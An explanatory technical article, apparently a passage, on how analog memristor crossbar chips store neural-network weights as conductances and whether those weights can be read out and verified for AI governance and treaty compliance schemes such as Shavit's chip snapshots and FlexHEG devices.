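# Reading and verifying model weights on analog memristor crossbar accelerators

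## What is an analog crossbar accelerator, and what does verifying weights mean?

An analog crossbar accelerator is a chip that runs neural networks with electrical currents. It stores the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, as the conductances of tiny memory devices at the crossings of a wire grid. Conductance is how readily a device passes current, the inverse of resistance. When voltages are applied to one side of the grid, the currents leaving the other side give the result of a calculation that would take an ordinary processor tens of thousands of separate multiplications and additions. The chips are attractive because they could save energy. On ordinary hardware, moving weights from memory to the processor can use more energy than the arithmetic. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections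 that analog chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for AI work, for models that fit on the arrays.

Verifying a chip's weights means confirming that the model on the chip is the one its owner has declared. Interest in doing this comes from proposals to regulate AI or to police treaties about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check compliance through hardware, includes schemes in which a chip regularly saves a record of its weights for an outside party. On a GPU this record is a string of bits, but a crossbar holds no such string, which is the first obstacle to verifying its weights.

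### From a layer to a grid of devices

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs: multiply every input by its own weight, then add up the products. With x_i for the inputs, y_j for the outputs and w_ij for the weight that links input i to output j,

y_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i

A layer's weights form a matrix and its inputs form a vector, so the layer performs a matrix-vector multiplication (MVM). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs a million multiplications. After the multiplication, a layer passes each output through an activation function, a simple non-linear rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The results become the inputs to the next layer.

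In a crossbar, row wires cross column wires, and a memory device sits at each crossing. The devices are memristors: electrical pulses set their resistance, and they then retain it. The chip applies input i as a voltage V_i on row i. By Ohm's law, a device with conductance G_ij then passes a current of G_ij V_i into column j, which is a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a wire add up. Column j therefore delivers

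I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

This is the same formula as the layer's, with conductances as the weights, voltages as the inputs and currents as the outputs. All the columns compute their outputs at once, and the weights stay in place.

### A 2 by 2 example

Weights can be negative and conductances cannot. The usual remedy, according to aihwkit's *Analog AI*, a page of documentation for an IBM simulation toolkit, is to spend at least two devices on each weight, one for the positive part and one for the negative. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026), in *RACE-AIMC*, give explicit formulas. Let G_min and G_max be the lowest and highest conductance in use, and let γ be the size of the largest weight in the layer. For a positive weight w, the positive device gets G_min + (|w|/γ)(G_max − G_min) and the negative device stays at G_min. For a negative weight the two swap roles. The difference between the devices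 gives the weight back:

w = γ (G⁺ − G⁻) / (G_max − G_min)

Their simulated chips use a range of 133 to 233 microsiemens (µS, the siemens being the unit of conductance). Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and a largest weight of 1, so that a weight of 1 corresponds to a difference of 100 µS:

| Weight | Value | Positive device | Negative device |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_11 (input 1 to output 1) | 1.0 | 233 µS | 133 µS |
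| w_21 (input 2 to output 1) | −0.5 | 133 µS | 183 µS |
| w_12 (input 1 to output 2) | 0.2 | 153 µS | 133 µS |
| w_22 (input 2 to output 2) | 0.8 | 213 µS | 133 µS |

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.5, and 0.2 V represents an input of 1. Row 1 then carries 0.2 V and row 2 carries 0.1 V. Each output has a column of positive devices and a column of negative ones.

For output 1, the positive column delivers 233 × 0.2 + 133 × 0.1 = 59.9 microamperes (µA), and the negative column delivers 133 × 0.2 + 183 × 0.1 = 44.9 µA. The difference is 15.0 µA. An input of 1 through a weight of 1 would give 100 µS × 0.2 V = 20 µA, so 15.0 µA represents 0.75. This matches the digital calculation, 1.0 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For output 2, the columns deliver 51.9 and 39.9 µA. The difference is 12.0 µA, which represents 0.6 and is also correct.

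Programming a real device does not set its conductance exactly to the target. If the device meant for 183 µS ends up at 185 µS, the current in the negative column of output 1 rises to 45.1 µA and the output falls from 0.75 to 0.74. A neural network usually still works with an error that small. Weights are also rounded before any physical error occurs, because Yousuf and Lueker-Boden allow only 256 conductance levels per device. The values 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 fall exactly on a level, but 0.5 falls halfway between two.

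Other designs encode weights differently. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025), a study for spacecraft, sets the idle device of each pair to zero. Karfakis and Gupta also describe a common-offset scheme, in which one device holds the weight and the chip subtracts a shared reference from the result. Converting conductances back into weights requires knowing the chip's encoding scheme and scale factor.

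### Which parts are analog and which are digital

Only the middle of the calculation is analog. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM research chip that works this way. Each of its 64 cores has a 256 by 256 crossbar, and the whole chip stores 4,194,304 weights.

An input arrives at a core as an 8-bit number. A converter turns it into a voltage pulse whose length, rather than height, represents the value. The array multiplies the inputs by the weights and sums the products. Then 256 analog-to-digital converters (ADCs), circuits that turn a measured current into a digital number, each produce two 12-bit results, one for the positive current and one for the negative. The remaining steps are digital. A processing unit corrects the gain and offset of each ADC, scales the result, applies the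 activation function and sends an 8-bit number to the next core. Digital control logic also directs the writing of the devices by program-and-verify, which repeatedly pulses a device and measures its conductance until it is near the target.

Layers are often larger than one array. Le Gallo and colleagues split a 2,016 by 224 matrix from an image-recognition network into eight pieces of 252 by 224, put each on its own core, and added the partial results digitally. In language models, more of the work is digital. Attention, which relates words to one another, includes some multiplications that use only numbers produced while the model runs. Karfakis and Gupta leave these to digital circuits, along with the model's input and output layers. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly in *Beyond Autoregression*, using a cluster of 16 analog chips. Their system cuts each weight matrix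 into tiles, moves weights from defective columns to spare ones, and keeps a database of where the weights are stored.

These engineers were not writing about verification, but their work has two consequences for it. Part of a declared model may be stored in ordinary digital memory, even on an "analog" system. The numbers read from the arrays also mean little without the record needed to put them back in order.

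### The contrast with a GPU

On a GPU, weights are stored as bits in memory chips beside the processor, which fetches them as needed. Each bit has two permitted states, and the circuits that read it restore a slightly weakened signal to one of them, so small disturbances don't accumulate. Copies of the same file on a disk, in a backup and in the memory of a thousand GPUs will therefore be identical.

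A conductance can take any value within its range, and nothing restores it to the intended value if it shifts. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) say that mapping a software-trained network onto analog hardware is "not a lossless operation", since devices differ and programming is imperfect. They conclude that the network must be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the particular system that will run it.

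A network's behavior can survive transfer to an analog chip fairly well, even though its exact weights change. Le Gallo and colleagues trained an image-recognition network entirely in software, adding artificial noise to make it more tolerant of errors, and then wrote it to the chip. It scored 92.81% on a standard test, against 93.67% in software. In simulation, Karfakis and Gupta got Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, to within 2.2 percentage points of its normal accuracy without retraining. Preserving behavior is nearly all an engineer needs, but it is much less help to an inspector who wants to match the exact weights.

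### Kinds of in-memory chip

Several technologies compute inside memory, but not all of them raise this problem. The memristors in analog crossbars are resistive RAM (RRAM) and phase-change memory (PCM). In RRAM, pulses form or dissolve a conducting path through a thin insulating layer. In PCM, pulses switch part of a material between an ordered state that conducts well and a disordered state that conducts badly. Both can also settle at conductances in between, and both keep their state without power.

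Flash memory stores charge inside a transistor, and the charge controls how much current the transistor passes. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes an IBM and Micron chip that sets each flash device to one of 16 conductance levels and obtains signed weights by subtracting one column's current from another's. The chip holds 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, over 70 times the density of the best PCM chip in the paper's comparison. A flash device is not a memristor, but it also stores weights as conductances, so an inspector would face much the same difficulty.

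SRAM, the fast memory found in every processor, instead stores data as bits. *IMC-CLINIC* (Chen, Chen and Verma, 2026) describes SRAM-based analog chips that add up the products in analog form inside the memory array and then digitize the sum. This addition introduces errors into the result but leaves the stored weights exact. SRAM also loses its contents when the power goes off, and its cells are bulky, so these chips tend to load weights piece by piece from a separate digital memory.

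Some chips use RRAM or PCM digitally, with one device for each bit of a weight. According to Le Gallo and colleagues, this design is highly accurate, but it needs several devices per weight and sometimes limits the chip to using as few as four rows at a time.

| Type of chip | What holds a weight | Exact bits? | Kept without power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRAM or PCM crossbar | Conductances of one or more devices | No | Yes |
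| Flash-based analog | Conductances of flash transistors | No | Yes |
| SRAM-based analog | Bits in SRAM cells | Yes | No |
| Digital in-memory | One device or cell per bit | Yes | RRAM and PCM yes, SRAM no |

One product can combine analog and digital storage. *CHIPSMORE* (2026), a design for language models, stores the fixed pretrained weights in analog RRAM and uses digital SRAM for the small add-on matrices that adapt the model to a task. An inspector therefore can't tell from the word "analog" on a data sheet whether exact weights can be obtained.

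### How a Verifier checks a digital chip

The standard check uses tools from computer security, including cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns any string of bits, from one word to a model of many gigabytes, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single input bit gives a completely different one. A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key, because only the holder can produce the signature and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

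Firmware is the low-level software that manages a chip, beneath the programs its owner loads. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes firmware that takes checkpoints at random moments by recording the weights held in a chip's memory, so that an inspector can later compare them with the developer's account of the training. The Prover is the party that must show it follows a rule, and the Verifier is the party that checks.

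Attestation is a signed statement by trusted hardware about what a device holds or runs. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version that covers model weights, on a server with an Nvidia H100 GPU and language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Applied to a declared file, the procedure runs like this:

1. The Prover declares a model by handing over the file or publishing its hash.
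2. The Verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the Prover cannot answer with an old statement.
3. The trusted hardware computes the hash of the weights in its protected memory and signs the hash together with the nonce.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the chip makers' certificates and confirms that the nonce is the right one.
5. The Verifier compares the signed hash with the hash of the declared file. If they match, every bit of the two is the same.

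The procedure has weak points. Duddu and He assume the hardware manufacturers are trustworthy and exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, and adds physical inspections for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the gap between today's commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a hostile state as substantial but narrowing. These doubts all concern whether the signed hash is genuine. The comparison in the last step is not in doubt, and an honest Prover with the right file always passes it.

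On a crossbar, the problem arises earlier, in the third step, because there are no bits to hash until the chip measures its conductances and converts them into numbers. In the 2 by 2 example, a device at 185 µS instead of 183 shifted one output by only 0.01, but if the measurement picks up that difference, the hash will be completely different from the declared one and the honest Prover will fail. Karfakis and Gupta's method complicates this further by deliberately storing a mathematically transformed version of each weight matrix, which computes the same function from different numbers. Can such a chip give a Verifier a digital record of its weights at all? If that record will never match the declared file bit for bit, what sort of match should count?

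## Which governance proposals need to read a model's weights from the chip?

Most proposals for verifying compliance with AI rules don't require reading weights from a chip. Of those that do, some need a record that matches a declared file bit for bit, while others could accept a close match. This difference may decide whether a scheme can work on a crossbar, but it hardly matters on a GPU, where every unaltered copy of the weights is identical. Shavit's scheme is the most detailed of those that read weights, and the later proposals for logging weights build on it.

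### How Shavit's protocol works

Shavit wanted governments to be able to tell whether anyone had used a large stock of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules, such as a cap on total computation or a ban on certain training data. The scheme assumes that the Prover would cheat only if it could avoid detection, and that it may have help from government hackers.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a shard, a slice of millions or billions of weights. The protocol then runs like this:

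1. At a random moment the chip's firmware interrupts its work and briefly freezes it. A Prover who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware copies the region of memory that holds the shard and sends the copy to the host computer. The Prover keeps it in long-term storage.
3. The firmware also hashes the region. It either stores the hash on the chip, in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.
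4. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
5. For each hash, the Prover supplies the stored shard. Only the original bits reproduce the hash.
6. The Prover also supplies a training transcript: the training data in order, the settings (including the random seed) and a series of checkpoints.
7. The Verifier reruns parts of the training to confirm that the transcript leads to the shard, then checks the transcript against the rules.

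The last two steps happen in a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Until then, the Prover hands over only hashes of the transcript, so the Verifier never sees the raw data.

One shard reveals little about a model, but it works as a fingerprint. Even with one bit per weight, a shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values, and training with a given set of data, settings and random seed produces almost exactly one of them.

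Snapshots can be rare. Let C be the number of chips the Prover owns, H the computation in the forbidden run, a the computation one chip performs in a day, T the length of the run in days, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day and T_m the length of the monitoring period. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to sample s chips per period, where

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m / T

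The fraction H / aTC is the share of the chips that the run occupies. The term 1 − e^(−f·T_m) is the chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot during the period. For example, a run of about 10^25 operations spread over a year would occupy 314 of a Prover's 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one within 30 days. About 770 inspections a year then give a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could look for a run of this size across ten million faster chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency has 280 nuclear inspectors.

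These numbers are encouraging for crossbars, where a readout means measuring every device. A slow readout may be tolerable once every ten days. A readout is more disruptive if the chip is one of thousands training together, since the others may have to wait for it.

### An exact hash and a tolerant rerun

Rerunning all of the training would cost as much as the original run. It would not reproduce the weights exactly either, because noise in the hardware makes even identical runs diverge. Shavit therefore borrows from proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The Verifier picks two checkpoints that lie k training steps apart, W_i and W_{i+k}. Starting from the earlier one, the Verifier repeats the k steps with the recorded data and obtains W′_{i+k}. The segment passes if

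‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖₂ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The limit ε (epsilon) is a small number that depends on the noise and on k. Suppose a checkpoint held only three weights, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80, and the rerun gave 0.51, −0.21 and 0.80. The distance is about 0.014, so the rerun would pass with an ε of 0.02, but it would fail a hash comparison.

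The protocol therefore already requires the shard to match its hash in every bit, but accepts an approximate match for the rerun.

Shavit wrote about digital chips, so what follows about crossbars is an inference. The firmware would have to hash and store the numbers from a readout. The hash would still match months later, even if those numbers differed noticeably from the declared weights, because it only shows that nobody has altered the record since. It would not match if the Prover kept no copy and measured the chip again, or handed over the reference weights instead of the readout. The measurement error would still affect the Verifier's comparison of the shard with the rerun, so ε would have to be larger to cover it.

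A larger ε leaves more room for a false transcript, and the protocol's check on transcripts is already weak. Published attacks get forged transcripts past the original proof-of-learning test. Shavit's Prover is also more dangerous than the forger Jia and colleagues considered, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. As a defense, the rules could require every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator, so that nobody can pass off one long run as several short ones. The Prover could also log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the snapshot will contain. Shavit leaves a provably secure and efficient test as an open problem.

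### What the scheme assumes about the chip

Shavit lists the hardware features that the logging depends on:

- The chip runs only firmware that its maker has signed, and can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running.
- The owner cannot go back to an older version of the firmware that lacks the logging.
- The chip can sign, authenticate and encrypt messages.
- The firmware can interrupt the chip and read its memory.
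- The firmware can run code on the chip's main processor, which makes hashing fast.

A crossbar could have the same signing and firmware protections as any other chip, but an array that only multiplies matrices cannot compute a hash, so the chip's digital circuits or the host computer would have to do the hashing. Shavit suggests a similar arrangement for chips without attestation hardware, in which they are permanently attached to a host processor that has it and the host runs the logging.

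The log also needs secure storage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes secure memory as essential to many such schemes. This memory keeps its contents without power and resists tampering, and ideally only one trusted component can read or write it. One suggestion in the paper is ordinary flash memory inside a secure enclosure, with a filtered power supply to guard against fault-inducing attacks. A crossbar chip would need separate digital storage for its log, because a hash with even one wrong bit is useless.

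On a GPU, the firmware must identify which region of memory holds the weights, because different programs put them in different places. Shavit proposes also logging the compiled program, so inspectors can reconstruct the layout. The crossbar equivalent would be a database of weight locations like the one in Feng and colleagues' system.

The protocol covers training, whereas the analog chips described so far mostly run trained networks. Shavit calls this use "particularly straightforward" in a footnote. The chip takes snapshots of the weights and inspectors verify them afterwards in a similar way, though on a crossbar this verification still needs a tolerance.

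### Weight logging in an international agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance. It assumes that well-resourced states will try to cheat. It lists on-chip weight logging as a way to show that known chips are not taking part in a forbidden training run.

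This version doesn't specify what the chip records. The chip could store a short hash or send the full weights to outside storage, ideally signing the record either way. For a GPU, either record can later confirm an exact match. The choice matters more for a crossbar, because a Verifier with the full readout can measure how far it is from the declared weights. A hash can't be used to measure that distance, so a Verifier with only the hash depends on the Prover having kept the readout.

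Scher and Thiergart rate weight logging as moderately feasible and estimate one to five years of development, but they do not treat it as indispensable. Data-center operators could keep a registry of training transcripts without any help from the chips, which Scher and Thiergart think is possible in under a year. Logs from individual chips would make a false registry harder to maintain. They estimate similar development times for the rest of the procedure: one to five years for partial reruns and one to six for a data center that both sides trust. They also doubt that a Verifier can ever be sure that only one transcript fits the logged weights.

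Scher and Thiergart's report also covers evaluations, which test what a model can do or how safe it is. A state that lets others test a model must also show that it deploys the same model afterwards. To confirm that the weights are the same in both settings, they would use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a chip that can be set to run only code both sides have approved. On digital hardware "the same" means identical, so this check, like the attestation of a declared file, needs an exact record.

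Another idea in the catalog is to detect training by watching whether the weights in memory change, since training updates them constantly and ordinary use does not. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how to implement this or how reliable it would be. It would be harder on a crossbar, because the stored conductances drift even when nobody is training. The check would need a threshold above the normal drift and read noise.

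Some of the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart consider most feasible do not require reading the weights. For example, an operator could wire chips into groups of 128, with only slow connections between the groups. These connections could still carry text answers, but they would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the network equipment in person and with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years, though better methods of distributed training might make it ineffective.

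### A second processor that checks the first

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the device as a substitute for a neutral inspector, which rival states would struggle to agree on. The guarantee processor issues signed "receipts" for the chip's work. It can combine detailed receipts into a simpler one showing, for instance, that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

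Scher and Thiergart suggest that the guarantee processor could compare the chip's memory with the operator's declared workload. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes ways to do this. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read its accelerators' memory directly, so a guarantee processor in a spare expansion slot could read the weights. However, Nvidia's confidential computing mode currently blocks this access, and a skilled attacker might forge the data on its way to the slot. The guarantee processor could take snapshots at random times and store their hashes, as in Shavit's scheme. The developer would later produce snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next.

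A crossbar has no comparable access point. On a chip like Le Gallo and colleagues', the conductances can be read only through the chip's own ADCs and control logic, so the guarantee processor would have to trust the circuits it is meant to check, unless those circuits were themselves secure. Petrie and Aarne raise the general problem when discussing another check, in which the guarantee processor recomputes random portions of the chip's results. They warn that this becomes difficult if the results depend on internal state that the guarantee processor cannot access or trust. They were not writing about analog chips, but a crossbar's conductances are internal state of this kind.

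The "interlock" design doesn't require reading the weights from the chip. It places the guarantee processor on the path that all data and instructions must take into the accelerator, and it treats the accelerator as a black box. The weights would pass through the interlock in digital form before the chip wrote them to the crossbar, so the interlock could hash them then.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their own estimates make this implausible for versions built into the accelerator. They estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Devices added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. The prototype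 that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use, so much work remains before such a device could check weights.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how such mechanisms could back one another up. They divide verification into four tasks:

- confirm that declared work took place as declared;
- confirm that the declared models, data and code follow the rules;
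- confirm that known data centers do no large-scale undeclared work;
- confirm that nobody has hidden a large stock of AI chips.

A "layer" is a set of similar mechanisms that covers all four tasks, so that each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others. They propose six:

1. **Security features in AI chips**, which make the chips record and sign what they do.
2. **Network taps**, which intercept data traveling between chips.
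3. **Analog sensors**, such as power meters, together with reruns of declared work on trusted chips. ("Analog" describes the sensors. The AI chips can be of any kind.)
4. **Whistleblower programs** for the staff of AI projects.
5. **Interviews** with those staff.
6. **National intelligence**, including spying on people, communications and computers.

Only the layer built into the chips needs access to the weights the chips hold. Its main mechanism is the workload certificate, a signed statement that a model came from particular code and data, or that an output came from a particular model. To issue one, the chip's system software has to identify the weights even if the Prover has disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Even an honest Prover may store disguised weights on a crossbar, for example by using Karfakis and Gupta's method.

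Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based layer to leave the smallest margin of error, but they doubt the security of existing chips. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections, and makers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Because analog accelerators would be new, they could have stronger protections from the start, which might be one advantage over the GPUs already in use.

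The layers that use taps and sensors use the model's weights but don't need to read them from the chip. The Prover declares the model as a digital file, under technical protections that keep it confidential, and trusted chips run tests on that file. The Verifier then needs evidence that the AI chips used the same model, which can come from reproducing their results or from checking the data that passed between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the second approach with a method for recording what enters and leaves a cluster, which gives a Verifier raw evidence for later checks.

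Reruns are harder if the Verifier doesn't trust the Prover's type of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could convert the code to run on the Verifier's hardware. Simulating an AI chip's circuits in full would be far too slow, and one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times. Converted code running on a digital chip would give slightly different outputs from the original work on a crossbar, so the comparison would again need a tolerance.

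The three layers that rely on people work the same way whatever hardware a data center uses. Large projects have involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues consider these layers the quickest to set up, but they can't say how well the layers would work against a small, closely watched team. They expect automation to reduce the number of people involved.

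### The proposals sorted by readout

The readout requirements in the table's first column are inferred from what each mechanism compares, because these works do not sort their mechanisms by readout. The estimates in years are Scher and Thiergart's from November 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, uses the rating "Requires R&D" for ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype. All the ratings are for digital hardware.

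| Readout needed | Mechanism | What the Verifier compares | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Attestation of a declared file | Hash of the weights on the chip with hash of the file | Commercial versions exist; versions fit for treaties require R&D |
| Exact | Proof that the tested and deployed models are the same | Weights in both settings | Simple versions close; security against states doubtful |
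| Exact | Weight log with a hash but no stored readout | Logged hash with hash of the reference weights | 1–5 years |
| Approximate | Shavit's snapshots, if the Prover keeps the readout | Readout with rerun training, within ε | Requires R&D |
| Approximate | Weight log with the full weights | Readout with the reference weights | 1–5 years |
| Approximate | Watching for training updates | Successive readouts | Under 3 years, but method unclear |
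| Exact or approximate | FlexHEG check of memory contents | Memory with the declared workload, by hash or by distance | 2–5 years; requires R&D |
| None | FlexHEG interlock | Data entering and leaving with the declared workload | 2–5 years; requires R&D |
| None | Network taps, or power sensors with reruns | Traffic, power use and results with declarations | Coarse power monitoring deployable; full layers need R&D |
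| None | Slow links between groups of chips | Network equipment with the agreed limits | 1–2 years |
| None | Inspections, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Physical and human evidence with declarations | Deployable now, with uncertain reliability |

Most of the mechanisms closest to use need no readout. Progress on the others has been slow. Seventeen months after Scher and Thiergart's estimates, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated proof of training, FlexHEGs and treaty-grade TEEs as requiring R&D. Crossbar versions of these mechanisms would also need a trustworthy analog readout.

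The importance of reading a chip's weights depends on the rule. A limit on total computation can be checked without knowing the weights on a particular chip. If a rule allows only tested models to be used, inspectors need to link the tested file to the chip that runs it. They could do this through the chip's weights, its outputs or a record of what its owner loaded.

### Two separate literatures

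No published work appears to apply weight verification to analog chips. Governance research tends to treat accelerators as interchangeable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes its analysis as "agnostic" to the type of AI accelerator. This approach is reasonable for tracking shipments or inspecting buildings, but it leaves out differences in how chips store weights.

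Engineers of analog chips study those differences for another purpose. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, for instance, characterize each accelerator in advance, because every chip has different manufacturing flaws and makes different mistakes. They use the measurements to choose the best accelerator for a task and to calculate a statistical guarantee. A Verifier would want much the same measurements to set a tolerance.

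Judging whether a crossbar can support these proposals requires drawing on two literatures. The engineering papers report how accurately people can write and measure conductances, and the governance papers describe what a Verifier would do with the measurements. Each literature has evidence for its own claims, but conclusions that combine them remain inferences until someone tries a verification protocol on an analog chip.

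## Can the conductances on a crossbar be read out as digital numbers?

Conductances can be read out as digital numbers on at least one working chip, IBM's HERMES, which Le Gallo and colleagues describe. The chip measures its memory devices individually while it writes weights to them, and outputs each measurement as a whole number. The engineers built this circuitry to program the chip accurately, so its usefulness to a Verifier is inferred from how the circuits work.

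### How HERMES measures one device

Each cell in a HERMES core's 256 by 256 crossbar stores one weight in four PCM devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. With g for the conductance of each device, the conductance of the whole cell is

G = (g₁⁺ + g₂⁺) − (g₁⁻ + g₂⁻)

Each core therefore has 262,144 devices, and the chip's 64 cores have 16,777,216 in total. Inputs enter along the columns and currents leave along the rows, the reverse of the layout in the 2 by 2 example, but the arithmetic is the same. Every row has its own ADC.

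In normal operation, each ADC receives the combined current of all the cells in its row. To measure one device, the chip disconnects the others in the row using transistors inside the cells. It selects devices along a diagonal, which has exactly one cell in each row, so all 256 ADCs can measure different devices at once. In a 4 by 4 array, the first diagonal would be cell 1 of row 1, cell 2 of row 2, cell 3 of row 3 and cell 4 of row 4. The next would start at cell 2 of row 1 and wrap around to cell 1 of row 4.

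The measurement takes 768 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second). The chip prepares the wires for 256 ns and then applies 0.2 V for 512 ns. Inside the ADC, the current drives an oscillator that runs faster when the current is larger, and a counter records the number of cycles as the digital reading.

Readings of single devices are fairly coarse. The devices have resistances of roughly 100,000 to 10 million ohms, so they carry only 0.02 to 2 µA at 0.2 V, while the same ADC has to handle up to about 100 µA during a multiplication. Its 12-bit counter can reach 4,095, but Le Gallo and colleagues set the top of the range for a single device at 80 counts, which gives around 80 usable steps, or a little more than 6 bits.

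Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* that this is hard to improve because measuring currents below 1 µA accurately takes precise circuits and long measurements, and the ADCs built into such cores usually aren't good enough. They also tried a lower-conductance type of PCM that uses less power, but the ADCs resolved its devices so poorly that conventional programming left large errors. More power-efficient chips may therefore be harder to read device by device.

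### Why writing usually requires reading

A programming pulse doesn't have an exactly predictable effect on a PCM device, so HERMES writes by trial and correction. When it uses two devices per weight, program-and-verify works like this:

1. The chip resets all four devices in a cell to near-zero conductance, then raises the two of the right sign to a high conductance.
2. It chooses one of the two for fine adjustment. For a large weight, the other stays high and carries part of the total. For a smaller weight, the chip resets the other.
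3. It sends the chosen device a pulse lasting 125 ns.
4. It measures the conductance.
5. If the reading is less than 5 counts from the target, it stops. Otherwise it adjusts the strength of the next pulse in proportion to the error and tries again, up to a limit of 30 rounds.

If the target is 40 counts, the chip accepts any reading from 36 to 44.

The measurement in step 4 is the one a Verifier would want, and a chip that writes its weights this way has to contain a readout path to make it. In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2026) state the rule that "a weight can accurately be written only if it can be accurately read". They used the same kind of loop to program their own chip, which has floating-gate cells closely related to flash memory.

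A readout could also become a standard function of the chip. In *Controll processors for CIM accelerators*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ning (2025) designed the digital control circuits for a memristor crossbar, with separate "read" and "verify" operations. The verify operation compares the stored data with the data the array should hold, rewrites faulty cells and substitutes a spare row for any that keeps failing. Ning tested the design only in simulation.

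### How long would a full readout take?

Le Gallo and colleagues don't report a time for reading a whole core, but their figures allow an estimate:

256 diagonals × 4 devices × 768 ns = 786,432 ns, or about 0.8 milliseconds

The calculation assumes that the chip measures each device once, that all 256 ADCs in a core work at the same time, and that switching between diagonals takes no extra time. It leaves out the time to move the data off the chip. It includes all four devices in every cell because a Verifier shouldn't rely on the Prover's claim that the idle ones are empty.

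Reading the whole chip would also take 0.8 milliseconds if all 64 cores could work at once, or about 50 milliseconds if they took turns. At 12 bits per device, the readings would total 25 megabytes. A channel as fast as one of the chip's core-to-core links (3.2 gigabits per second) could carry them in another 63 milliseconds, although the actual connection to the outside may be slower. Taking a hundred readings of each device to average out noise would require only about five seconds of measurement with the cores taking turns.

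Speed is therefore unlikely to rule out the snapshots in Shavit's scheme, which a chip might take once every ten days. The volume of data could be more of a problem. Phi-4, the language model with 14 billion weights, would need about 3,340 chips of this size. The chips could all take their readings at once, but those readings would fill 84 gigabytes, three times as much as the same model in a 16-bit format.

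*Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023) describes how repeated read pulses gradually degrade a memristor's stored state. An occasional readout would add very little to this wear, because every multiplication applies such pulses too. A HERMES core takes 520 ns per multiplication in its more precise mode, so a busy core could perform almost two million a second.

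### Estimating the weights from inputs and outputs

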